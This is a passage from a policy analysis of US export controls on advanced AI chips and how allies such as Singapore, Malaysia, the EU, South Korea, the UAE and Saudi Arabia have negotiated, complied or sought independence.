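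This objection was stronger when Washington opposed most AI regulation. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that by December Congress had three serious bills that would let the Commerce Department block dangerous models. They say the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released, would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The White House SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

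None of the three bills is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also contains BIS. That would make it easier to coordinate testing and chip licences, but foreign governments might reasonably suspect that trade policy would influence both.

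American policy also changes quickly, as the Diffusion Rule showed. A developer whose chips have two or three years of useful life left might decide to wait for the next change.

### Allies and substitutes

The United States needs its allies' help to enforce any rule based on chips, because much of the supply chain is under their jurisdiction. If France refused to cooperate, other European governments could join it, as in the 1982 pipeline dispute, and they would then have less reason to help with controls on China.

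A safety condition would also make independence from American technology more attractive. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) advised Washington to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power by giving them useful American AI applications. Threatening to withhold chips over a safety test would increase that demand. Huawei could advertise that its processors come without American inspections, even if few European developers would choose them today.

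US leverage over Europe, at least, would decline slowly, because no European company can replace Nvidia or TSMC within a few years. Washington could therefore probably enforce one modest test without losing much leverage. Repeated demands would be riskier, especially if they went beyond catastrophic risks to matters on which democracies disagree.

O'Keefe's club would avoid much of this resentment, because France would test Mistral under standards that France had helped to write. The United States would have to accept the same standards for OpenAI and Anthropic and let foreign inspectors check that it was enforcing them.

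## What allied governments can do

O'Keefe's club would give allied governments a say in the rules that come with American chips. At present they can comment on a BIS rule, lobby Congress or adapt, but the US government sets the rules.

A government that follows US export controls lets its companies keep buying the best chips on the market and stays on good terms with a country that may also supply its weapons and intelligence. CSIS warns that allies may fear losing both if they refuse. But the government gives up some control over companies on its own soil, since BIS can stop a Singapore firm from selling used processors to another firm in Singapore.

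Sometimes a government also gives up some control over its own rules. Under a trade agreement that the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025, if Washington had restricted imports from another country and considered the restriction relevant to US security, it could have notified Malaysia. Malaysia would then have had to adopt an equivalent measure or agree on a timetable for one.

Governments in this position have tried to negotiate access, to trade cooperation for exemptions, and to build alternatives of their own.

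### Singapore offers inspections

Singapore is a close security partner of the United States, though not a treaty ally, and American warships regularly use its naval base. In December 2025 it signed the Pax Silica declaration, a US-led commitment to secure the AI supply chain. Eleven months later BIS put Singapore on the list of five countries that need licences for advanced chips.

Singapore looks suspicious partly because of how companies record their sales. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) cites 2025 statistics showing that Nvidia attributed 22% of its global revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of its chips are used there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most of the other chips sold through Singapore never enter the country, because sellers ship them straight to their final destinations. He thought Singapore could manage the effect on that trade and was more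 concerned about chips for local companies and data centres.

Wong responded on 17 November, a day after BIS announced the rule, by offering to facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore use their chips, as the government had done when BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025. The same day Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, met BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler. They agreed to follow up on "practical arrangements" to give users in Singapore continued trusted access to American technology, but the agreement did not exempt Singapore from the rule.

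Wong also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it acts against companies that break its own laws. This is a sensible compromise for a small state, because its police don't have to enforce US rules and BIS still gets information that would otherwise be hard to get. An American inspector who finds empty server racks can't seize anything in Singapore, but BIS can refuse the operator's next licence.

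Singapore says it has received less cooperation from the US than it has given. Its home affairs ministry said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, particularly in a case involving the American server maker Super Micro. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports the complaint alongside Teo's more diplomatic view that one dispute should not define the relationship.

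Washington's public reply was friendly. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top economic official, said on 1 December that the United States wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". According to *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026), he added that officials must find out both where a chip is and whether anyone abroad is using it remotely. Singapore's inspections could help with both if operators have to show who their remote customers are.

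Helberg also promised that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access. The promise has limited value, because the State Department only advises on licence applications, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. On 27 November Singapore's Deputy Prime Minister, Gan Kim Yong, said his government still had not confirmed whether Nvidia had halted server shipments to Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026).

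The most useful US concession would be to extend the exemption for American-owned data centres to Singapore companies that pass a security review. Singapore can ask for this in comments on the rule until 19 January. Without this change, Singapore can still grow as an AI hub by attracting American companies. OpenAI opened a laboratory there in May 2026, and Anthropic opened an office in October. But such growth would do little for Singapore's own cloud companies.

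Besides imposing a licence requirement for listed countries, BIS reduced the number of ways a chip designer in one of them can show a foundry that its product is not an AI chip. A Singapore company could therefore find it harder to get its designs made at TSMC, even if it has never rented out processors.

### Malaysia complies and asks for evidence

Malaysia had more to lose than Singapore. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion, according to *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026). One of Mustaffa's sources, an anonymous person who had managed a Malaysian data-centre project, guessed that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia might never materialise. A property consultant in Johor also expected projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers to have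 trouble raising money.

Malaysia had tried to reassure Washington well before the rule. In July 2025 its trade ministry (MITI) required a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) based this on a "catch-all" clause in Malaysian law, under which a company must give at least 30 days' notice if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse the goods. The permit gave Malaysian officials a chance to stop smuggling, but it did not address Chinese companies renting the chips remotely.

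The October 2025 trade agreement went much further. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), reproduced by The American Presidency Project, would have required Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", to stop its companies from filling orders that American companies had to refuse, and to cooperate in restricting deals with companies on the Entity List. In return, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it applies its own export controls, but would not have been required to.

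The agreement drew strong criticism in Malaysia. Yin (2025), in *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, argued that it could erode the country's freedom to set industrial policy. Malaysia never ratified it, and even the trade minister who negotiated it conceded that it was lopsided, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. Malaysia had accepted the terms to get lower tariffs, so it had much less to gain from the agreement after the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the president could not impose such tariffs under emergency powers. In March, the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void". RANE (2026) noted that neither government had given formal written notice of termination, but Washington has little to enforce because the agreement never entered into force.

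Malaysia nevertheless did much of what the agreement would have required. On 18 November, Johari told data centres to comply with the new American rule and said it would give investors "clear direction". Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he asked US officials to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to services for third parties. After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia advised operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. This goes beyond an ordinary Entity List entry, which restricts supplies of goods and technology but does not forbid leasing space to a listed company.

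Johari was less accommodating about the accusations, saying Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules and that he wanted to see shipping documents before acting. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

Singapore offered inspections and Malaysia offered compliance, but both remained on the list. They have received praise and meetings for cooperating, but so far no exemption. Neither government made a complaint comparable to the Dutch one, that extraterritorial controls are unacceptable between partners. They have more reason to avoid provoking Washington, since unlike the Netherlands they cannot count on the support of 26 other EU governments, and the United States is Malaysia's largest foreign investor.

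### Chips in the EU–US trade statement

The European Union negotiated over chips as part of a much bigger trade deal. In a joint statement in August 2025, the United States agreed to cap most tariffs on European goods at 15%. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also agreed to seek "technology security requirements" in line with American ones, so that the chips would not leak to "destinations of concern". The United States promised to try to make the exports easier once those requirements were in place.

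Mistral's bank loan of $830 million for 13,800 GB300s comes to about $60,000 per installed processor. At that price, $40 billion would pay for about 665,000 of them, or 48 sites the size of Bruyères-le-Châtel. This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because the European Commission doesn't buy most of Europe's chips and can't order companies to buy them. European companies might well have spent the money anyway, because they had no good alternative to Nvidia.

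The security promise could matter more. If Europe adopted American rules on who may use a data centre, a company in Lyon might have to turn away a Chinese customer under French law as well as American law. But the Commission would have trouble delivering this because it would depend on all 27 member states. CSIS points out that they still write and enforce their own export controls, and that the EU has no equivalent of BIS.

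EU countries need no licence for advanced chips today, but the trade statement did not cause this. The Trump administration had already abandoned the Diffusion Rule, with its caps on 17 EU members, three months before the statement.

### Buying a complete American system

The US government also wants allies to buy complete AI packages, not only chips. Under the American AI Exports Program, set up by an executive order in July 2025, groups of companies offer foreign buyers processors, data-centre equipment, cloud services, models, security and applications for uses such as healthcare or farming. The government can help with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. Every package must still comply with US export controls.

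The programme shows that American policy includes promoting technology abroad as well as withholding it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November restrictions in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it also promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. The two aims are compatible if the main concern is who controls the chips. But a Malaysian buyer might reasonably wonder why one part of the Commerce Department promotes a product that another part may refuse to license.

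A complete package would suit a government that has money but few engineers. It could get a working system from one group of suppliers, perhaps with cheaper finance, instead of assembling one itself. But it would depend on American companies at every stage. A hospital that uses an American model through an American cloud could lose access in an afternoon, as users of Anthropic's Fable 5 did in June 2026, while one that runs an open-weight model on its own processors can keep working if relations with Washington worsen.

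A careful buyer could accept the hardware and insist on running the data centre itself, with an open-weight model as a backup. In February 2026 the White House said it would let leading AI companies from partner countries join some of the packages. That might help a company like Mistral win customers, though joining would give it another reason to stay on good terms with the US government.

### South Korea's factories in China

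South Korea has spent four years seeking exemptions for factories that its companies had already built in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes memory chips in Wuxi and Dalian. By industry estimates, Xi'an produces more than a third of Samsung's flash memory, and Wuxi produces around 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM, the working memory in computers. The factories use American machines and need more of them, so the October 2022 export controls could gradually have made the factories obsolete.

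BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix a one-year exemption from its export controls in 2022. In October 2023 it made them validated end users, which let them bring approved equipment into their plants in China indefinitely without applying for each shipment. In return, they accepted limits on what they could do at those plants. Both companies also won American subsidies for plants in the United States, about $4.7 billion for Samsung and up to $458 million for SK Hynix, on terms that restrict the expansion of advanced production in China for ten years.

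Seoul could present this as a successful bargain in which the companies kept factories worth tens of billions of dollars and the United States limited upgrades to them. But on 29 August 2025, four days after President Lee Jae-myung met Trump in Washington, BIS announced that it would withdraw the status at the end of the year. BIS said it would license the equipment needed to run the existing plants, but not to expand them or improve their technology.

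Both companies got annual approvals for 2026 shortly before the deadline. CSIS describes one-year waivers that let them import foreign DUV machines. The factories are still running, but Samsung has to plan production in Xi'an around a decision BIS makes every winter, and an annual approval is a poor basis for investing in equipment that lasts ten years or more.

This kind of exemption also gives Washington new leverage. Before 2022, Samsung needed no permission to install an American etching machine in Xi'an. Now the US government can ask for something in return each time the approval expires, and Seoul has a reason to avoid disputes in the months before. The MATCH Act would exempt existing Korean plants in China from its factory restrictions, but it would not require BIS to approve everything their owners want to buy for them.

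South Korea has bargaining power because Nvidia depends on memory from SK Hynix and Samsung. Memory is already scarce, so shutting SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi would raise prices for American data centres too. Korean companies also benefit from South Korea's wider relationship with the United States. In October 2025 Nvidia promised to supply more than 260,000 processors to the Korean government and several large companies, nearly 19 times as many as Mistral has at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

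The Korean case suggests that alignment works best when the ally controls something the United States needs, and that even then Washington can end the exemption whenever it wants. A government that gets such an exemption should probably use the time to move production elsewhere.

### Europe's gigafactories

The EU is trying to reduce its dependence by building more of its own computing capacity. According to Xinhua, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November 2026 that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" at a cost of about €30 billion. These are large computing centres for training and running models. The Commission's initial idea in 2025 was for each site to have about 100,000 advanced chips.

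Seven sites of that size would need 700,000 processors and about two gigawatts of electricity. At Mistral's cost per chip, they would cost about $42 billion, somewhat more than €30 billion at recent exchange rates. The project would be a big step for Europe, but the whole budget is only a little more than Anthropic raised in one funding round in February.

The EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed a more ambitious target at the end of November: 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030. The difficulty is that the total is growing so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If that continued for four years, capacity would grow by a factor of

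2^(48/7) ≈ 116

Europe would then need 116 times as much computing power just to keep its present share. Growth will probably slow well before then because chips and electricity are already scarce, but even if capacity doubled only once a year, Europe would need 16 times as much. All countries other than the United States and China together received less than a fifth of the computing power added since 2022, so the blueprint's proposal of a 15% share for Europe looks very optimistic. Its other proposal, to concentrate on fields such as health, manufacturing and robotics, seems more realistic. EUbusiness reported both proposals.

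The EU is also using legislation. A proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is part of the Commission's plans, described by CSIS, to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within seven years. An existing law, the Data Act, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor and, from 12 January 2027, bars them from charging for the switch. This should weaken American commercial leverage a little by making it cheaper for a French company, for example, to leave Microsoft, provided a European supplier has enough chips to serve it.

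The European Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. In 2025 the EU's auditors said the EU was very unlikely to meet that target, citing the Commission's forecast of 11.7%. The Commission has been working on a second act, but new subsidies won't quickly give Europe a foundry that can make Nvidia's best processors.

### How much of it still runs on Nvidia chips?

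Nearly all of Europe's new AI computing capacity will probably use American-designed chips. JUPITER, the EU's most powerful supercomputer, contains about 24,000 Nvidia processors. LUMI in Finland uses AMD processors, and so will Alice Recoque, a supercomputer planned for France. To attract customers, a gigafactory operator will almost certainly have to offer Nvidia or AMD processors, because customers' software runs on them.

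European companies are designing alternatives to American chips. Axelera, a Dutch firm, is developing an AI processor with up to €61.6 million from a European supercomputing programme. The full amount would buy about 1,000 installed Nvidia GB300s. Even a successful design would, like SiPearl's processor, need American software and a foundry that uses American machines.

| Stage | What Europe has or plans | What still depends on the United States |
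|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral's open-weight models | Chips for training the next ones |
| Cloud services | European suppliers and easier switching | Chips, and often the software that manages them |
| Data centres | Seven gigafactories | Nvidia or AMD processors |
| Chip design | SiPearl, Axelera | Design software and the foundries' machines |
| Chip production | A foundry in Dresden for older kinds of chip | American machines and parts |

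The gigafactories would still protect Europe against some threats. An American cloud company could no longer cut off a developer that trains its models in a gigafactory, and a European open-weight model would survive a repeat of the June 2026 order. But BIS could stop the delivery of new processors as easily as it can now.

The plans would make Europe less vulnerable to a sudden interruption but leave its long-term dependence largely intact. They would still be useful, because processors already installed would give European governments a few years to negotiate.

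### The EU's blocking statute

The EU also has laws meant to protect its companies from foreign pressure. It adopted the blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies to obey the foreign laws listed in its annex, unless the Commission gives permission. It also prevents European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws and lets companies sue for their losses.

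The EU's blocking statute has no effect on American chip controls because the EAR are not in its annex. The Commission could add them unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. It has had good reason not to, because if BIS then forbade ASML to supply a Chinese factory, the company would have to break either American or European law. The EU could fine ASML for complying with the American order, but it could not replace Cymer's lasers if Washington cut them off.

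Iran shows how such a conflict tends to end. When the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, the Commission added them to the annex. Large companies such as Total and Siemens withdrew from Iran anyway, because the American market mattered more to them. They could usually give a commercial reason for leaving, which made it hard to prove that they were obeying American law. European governments set up a payment company, INSTEX, to keep some trade going, but it completed only one transaction before closing in 2023.

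A 2021 ruling by the EU's highest court both strengthened and weakened the statute. In 2018 Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary had cut off telephone and internet services to a branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions. The court ruled that the bank could rely on the statute, and that the telephone company might have to prove it had not acted because of the sanctions. But the court also said that a judge must consider whether forcing a company to keep its customer would cause it disproportionate losses. The companies that US penalties would hurt most therefore have the strongest case for complying with the sanctions. Deutsche Telekom, for example, earned about half its revenue in the United States.

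### The anti-coercion instrument

A newer EU law, the anti-coercion instrument, is directed at governments instead of companies. It has been in force since December 2023 and applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts or restrictions on intellectual property. These responses could hurt American technology companies far more than a blocking order could.

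An ordinary chip control doesn't clearly meet the definition, because BIS can say it wants to keep chips from China, not to change European policy. The MATCH Act fits much better, because it would give the Netherlands 150 days to adopt particular controls or face American ones. The US trade representative's threat against Mistral and other European companies also fits, since it was explicitly about the EU's digital rules.

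The process is slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member states then have about eight weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place. These two steps can take roughly 180 days, longer than the MATCH Act's basic deadline for an ally, and negotiations would follow before any retaliation.

Politics is a bigger obstacle to using the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument. European leaders discussed using it in January 2026 after Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland, but he withdrew the threat within days. A dispute over ASML would directly affect fewer countries, while American retaliation could expose all 27 member states to tariffs or reduced military support.

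Neither law protects a company from losing access to American technology, the penalty it fears most. A European foundry customer that ignores BIS could lose that access within a week, while the EU could offer only a lawsuit or retaliation much later. Europe fared better in the 1982 pipeline dispute, but its companies needed less from the United States then, and their governments were willing to order them to disobey Washington.

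### Interdependence or sovereignty?

The strongest reason for allies to accept interdependence is that self-sufficiency would be very expensive and give them worse AI. A French hospital gains little from a French processor that does half the work of a foreign one at the same price. No country, including the United States, has the whole supply chain at home. An ally that tried to build one would divert engineers and money from industries where it already does well.

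The United States also depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so a serious dispute with any of them would hurt American companies. CSIS uses the term "strategic indispensability" for the power that comes from making something others need. On this view, the Netherlands should spend its money on keeping ASML ahead instead of helping to build an inferior European Nvidia.

Supporters of sovereignty reply that mutual dependence hasn't stopped Washington from acting alone. It withdrew the Korean companies' status although it needed their memory chips, and restricted Singapore although Singapore had cooperated. Allies' leverage is also hard to use. The Dutch government could threaten to withhold lithography machines from Intel, but ASML would lose sales and the Netherlands might lose American military support. BIS has far more practice at making such threats and was designed to carry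 them out.

Much of this disagreement disappears when each kind of dependence is considered separately. The case for sovereignty is good for models and cloud services but rather poor for processors. Europe can replace an American cloud service within a few years and keep an open-weight model on hand for very little money, and these are the services that Washington can interrupt fastest. Replacing Nvidia and TSMC would take far longer, and it isn't urgent for a European government that owns enough chips to keep its hospitals and ministries running.

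Smaller countries have fewer options. Malaysia can use open-weight models as easily as France, but it now needs a US licence for locally owned chips, and it has no company like ASML or SK Hynix to give it bargaining power. It might do better by negotiating alongside Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which face the same requirement and together host most of the region's data centres. So far each government has mostly negotiated with Washington alone.

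## AI chips and the Middle East

In July 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) got permission for some of its own companies to import advanced AI chips without a licence. Singapore and Malaysia are still asking for the same permission. The UAE took almost three years to get it, and had more to offer than either country, including a lot of money, plentiful electricity and help in a war.

### G42 gives up Huawei

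In October 2023, BIS began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, mainly because it feared that China would get chips through third countries that it could no longer buy directly. At the same time, it added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, to the Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

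In the UAE, the requirement mattered most to G42, the country's main AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the president's brother and the national security adviser, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* (2026). G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 sold its Chinese investments soon afterwards.

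In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. G42 dropped Huawei as a supplier, though no rule required it to, because it could see that BIS was unlikely to approve chips for a data centre full of Huawei equipment. It did this before anyone had promised it a particular number of chips.

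### A five-gigawatt campus

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, days after his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the UAE's chip imports. During the visit, the UAE announced a joint campus of data centres that would use five gigawatts of electricity (Hancock, 2026, *Does the Nvidia turmoil spell trouble for the Gulf's AI ambitions?*). That is 125 times the capacity of Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with Nvidia and other American companies.

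Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies the rest. If each chip needs as much capacity as Mistral's GB300s do, the finished campus could hold about 1.7 million chips, more than three years of imports at that rate.

The agreement did not replace export licences, and those came slowly. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the UAE to make its promised investments in the United States first. In early November, Microsoft announced a licence for its own data centres in the UAE, but the licence did not cover G42, its main partner there, according to The American Bazaar.

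On 19 November the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* (2025) announced approvals for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi company. Each could buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS was still discussing those requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance.

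The 35,000 chips for G42 were about a third of what it was promised for a single year in the preliminary agreement. They would use around 100 megawatts, or 2% of the planned campus's power capacity. But their combined TPP of 2.1 billion was more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country over three years.

### The July 2026 rule

BIS removed most of the remaining obstacles on 10 July 2026. It moved the UAE out of country groups D:3 and D:4, which restrict exports because of chemical, biological and missile concerns, and into A:5, a group of mostly close American partners. Countries in A:5 ordinarily need no licence for advanced AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted a list of approved recipients. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out the changes.

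| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | None until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | None |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Required, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Required |

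The Wall Street Journal later overstated this access by describing it as the same as European countries have. An ordinary company in France can buy GB300s without a licence, while one in Dubai needs a licence unless it is on the list. BIS announced no change to this arrangement in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

Getting onto the list should be much quicker than getting a series of licences. A company asks BIS for an advisory opinion, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a seller must check that the final recipient and every end user are on the list. An unapproved company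 therefore can't simply buy through an approved one.

The most unusual condition is that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. If they don't, their approval lapses and they must apply again. In its explanation, BIS doesn't say whether registration in Delaware would be enough or whether Americans must own most of the shares. People familiar with the discussions told The Wall Street Journal that G42 planned to be owned mostly by US investors, according to The Jerusalem Post. Becoming a US company would expose G42 to rules that now affect it only indirectly, such as the ban on American investment in many Chinese AI companies.

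BIS has made foreign companies change their customers and suppliers before. Here it is using access to chips to get a national champion to change its nationality, which has no exact precedent in the history of these controls.

BIS expected the rule to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year and $950 in paperwork. Experts told The Wall Street Journal that the new access to chips could be worth billions of dollars. Both estimates may be right, since one application can cover tens of thousands of processors.

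### Why BIS changed its mind

BIS gave military reasons first. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and BIS wrote that the country had "played a key role" during Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). BIS did not say what the UAE had done.

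It also mentioned trade and investment, claiming that the UAE has over $1 trillion of foreign direct investment in the United States, and praised the UAE's own export controls. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country, who works with local authorities against smuggling. The $1 trillion figure is hard to believe. Official American statistics put such investment in the tens of billions, so the figure probably includes shares and bonds held by Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds.

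The war seems to have affected the timing more than the substance. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years. After the strikes began, they went directly to the White House, citing the trade benefits India had gained after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. The exemption for American companies also had an obvious commercial purpose.

The UAE's side of the bargain included more than military help:

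- It promised to match its data centres at home with investment in American ones, a commitment it reaffirmed in July, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). It had also pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is roughly two and a half times its annual economic output, so it probably counts money that its funds would have invested anyway.
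- Under the preliminary agreement, American companies would get four-fifths of the imported chips.
- G42 accepted security and reporting conditions, and the government agreed to bring its rules against diversion closer to American ones.
- G42 gave up its Chinese hardware and investments.

In return, the approved recipients got chips without licences. The UAE government and the approved American companies can also import many other controlled goods more easily, including some military items, satellites and equipment for nuclear power. Restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programmes ended. Egan and colleagues add that approved companies will have to make fewer filings with CFIUS when they buy stakes in American businesses.

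### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia founded Humain in May 2025, just before Trump's visit, to build data centres and develop Arabic-language models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to The Decoder's *Saudi Arabia founds AI company "Humain"*, and the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns it. *U.S. to Supply Middle Eastern AI Hubs* reports that American companies including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Qualcomm soon made deals with Humain or G42.

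Humain could avoid Huawei from the start, whereas G42 had to break with it. In October 2025 Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise never to buy Huawei equipment (Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025)). The approval for 35,000 chips came three weeks later.

On the day of the approval, Humain said it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips; 35,000 would be about 6% of that. It also planned a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI, which could hold around 170,000 GB300s, and a 100-megawatt one with AMD and Cisco.

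In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a programme of about 27,000 processors and up to 84 megawatts, starting before the end of the year. An unnamed American customer is due to use 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The processors would fit within the 2025 approval if they were GB300s. The Commerce Department set the limit in GB300 equivalents, so more powerful processors would each use up more of it.

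Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the July rule. It is still in group D:4, so under the November 2026 rule Humain needs a licence for chips beyond those already approved. American companies apparently need one too, because BIS limited its November exemption for them to the five newly listed countries. As a result, Microsoft can ship GB300s to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence but not to one near Riyadh.

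### Qatar and Israel

Qatar is also in group D:4, so its companies need licences for advanced chips. In December 2025, its sovereign fund and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion partnership for AI data centres, and the project will depend on those licences.

Israel is also in D:4, but BIS exempts it from the D:4 chip requirement because it belongs to A:6, another group of partner countries. Israeli companies, like French ones, can therefore normally buy the chips without a licence. The Diffusion Rule would have ended this advantage by capping Israel's imports. The US would have found it awkward to pressure Israel through Nvidia in any case, because thousands of the company's engineers work there.

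### Gulf money in American AI

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar also have something that American AI companies want: sovereign funds that can write very large cheques.

MGX raised $49 billion for an AI fund and aims for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* (2026). The fund is about eight times the size of the EU's Scaleup Europe Fund. Exact stakes are often secret, but some amounts are public.

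| Gulf investor | Investment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mubadala (UAE) | Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, 2024 | About $500 million |
| MGX (UAE) | OpenAI's funding round, October 2024 | Undisclosed part of $6.6 billion |
| MGX, with BlackRock, Nvidia and others | Purchase of Aligned Data Centers, announced in 2025 | $40 billion in total |
| MGX, as one of several lead investors | Anthropic's funding round, February 2026 | Undisclosed part of $30 billion |
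| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, early 2026 | $3 billion |

These stakes bring limited influence, and none gives a Gulf government control of a leading American developer. Influence is more likely to come from a developer's hope of further investment, as it does when American funds invest in Mistral. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried about this in a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025. He thought $100 billion or more was available in the Middle East, and that the prospect of investment in later rounds could give investors there some soft power over the company. He was willing to accept purely financial investments but still opposed large training clusters in the region.

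Electricity may give Abu Dhabi more leverage over American developers than investment does. Those developers struggle to get power for new data centres, and Abu Dhabi has offered a site of about 26 square kilometres with five gigawatts. That is roughly two and a half times what Europe's seven planned gigafactories would need. A developer can replace an investor fairly quickly, but it can't move a one-gigawatt data centre. If OpenAI came to depend on the site, Emirati officials could delay an expansion or raise the price of power without breaking any American rule.

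They would be taking a risk, though, because the campus needs a steady supply of new American chips. For now the UAE has more to lose from a breakdown than any single American company does. That could change if American developers put a large share of their computing power there.

### Drone strikes on data centres

Iran attacked American data centres in the Gulf with swarms of drones the day after the first US and Israeli strikes. More than six months later, damaged Amazon facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

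Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centres that are meant to fail independently. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore anything stored only in one of its three UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that in Bahrain the damage spread across several zones and effectively took the whole region offline. Customers who had followed the usual advice to keep copies in a second zone could still have lost access to everything in Bahrain. These were general cloud facilities, but an AI training cluster would be at least as vulnerable. At Mistral's cost per chip, 35,000 installed GB300s are worth about $2.1 billion, while an Iranian attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars.

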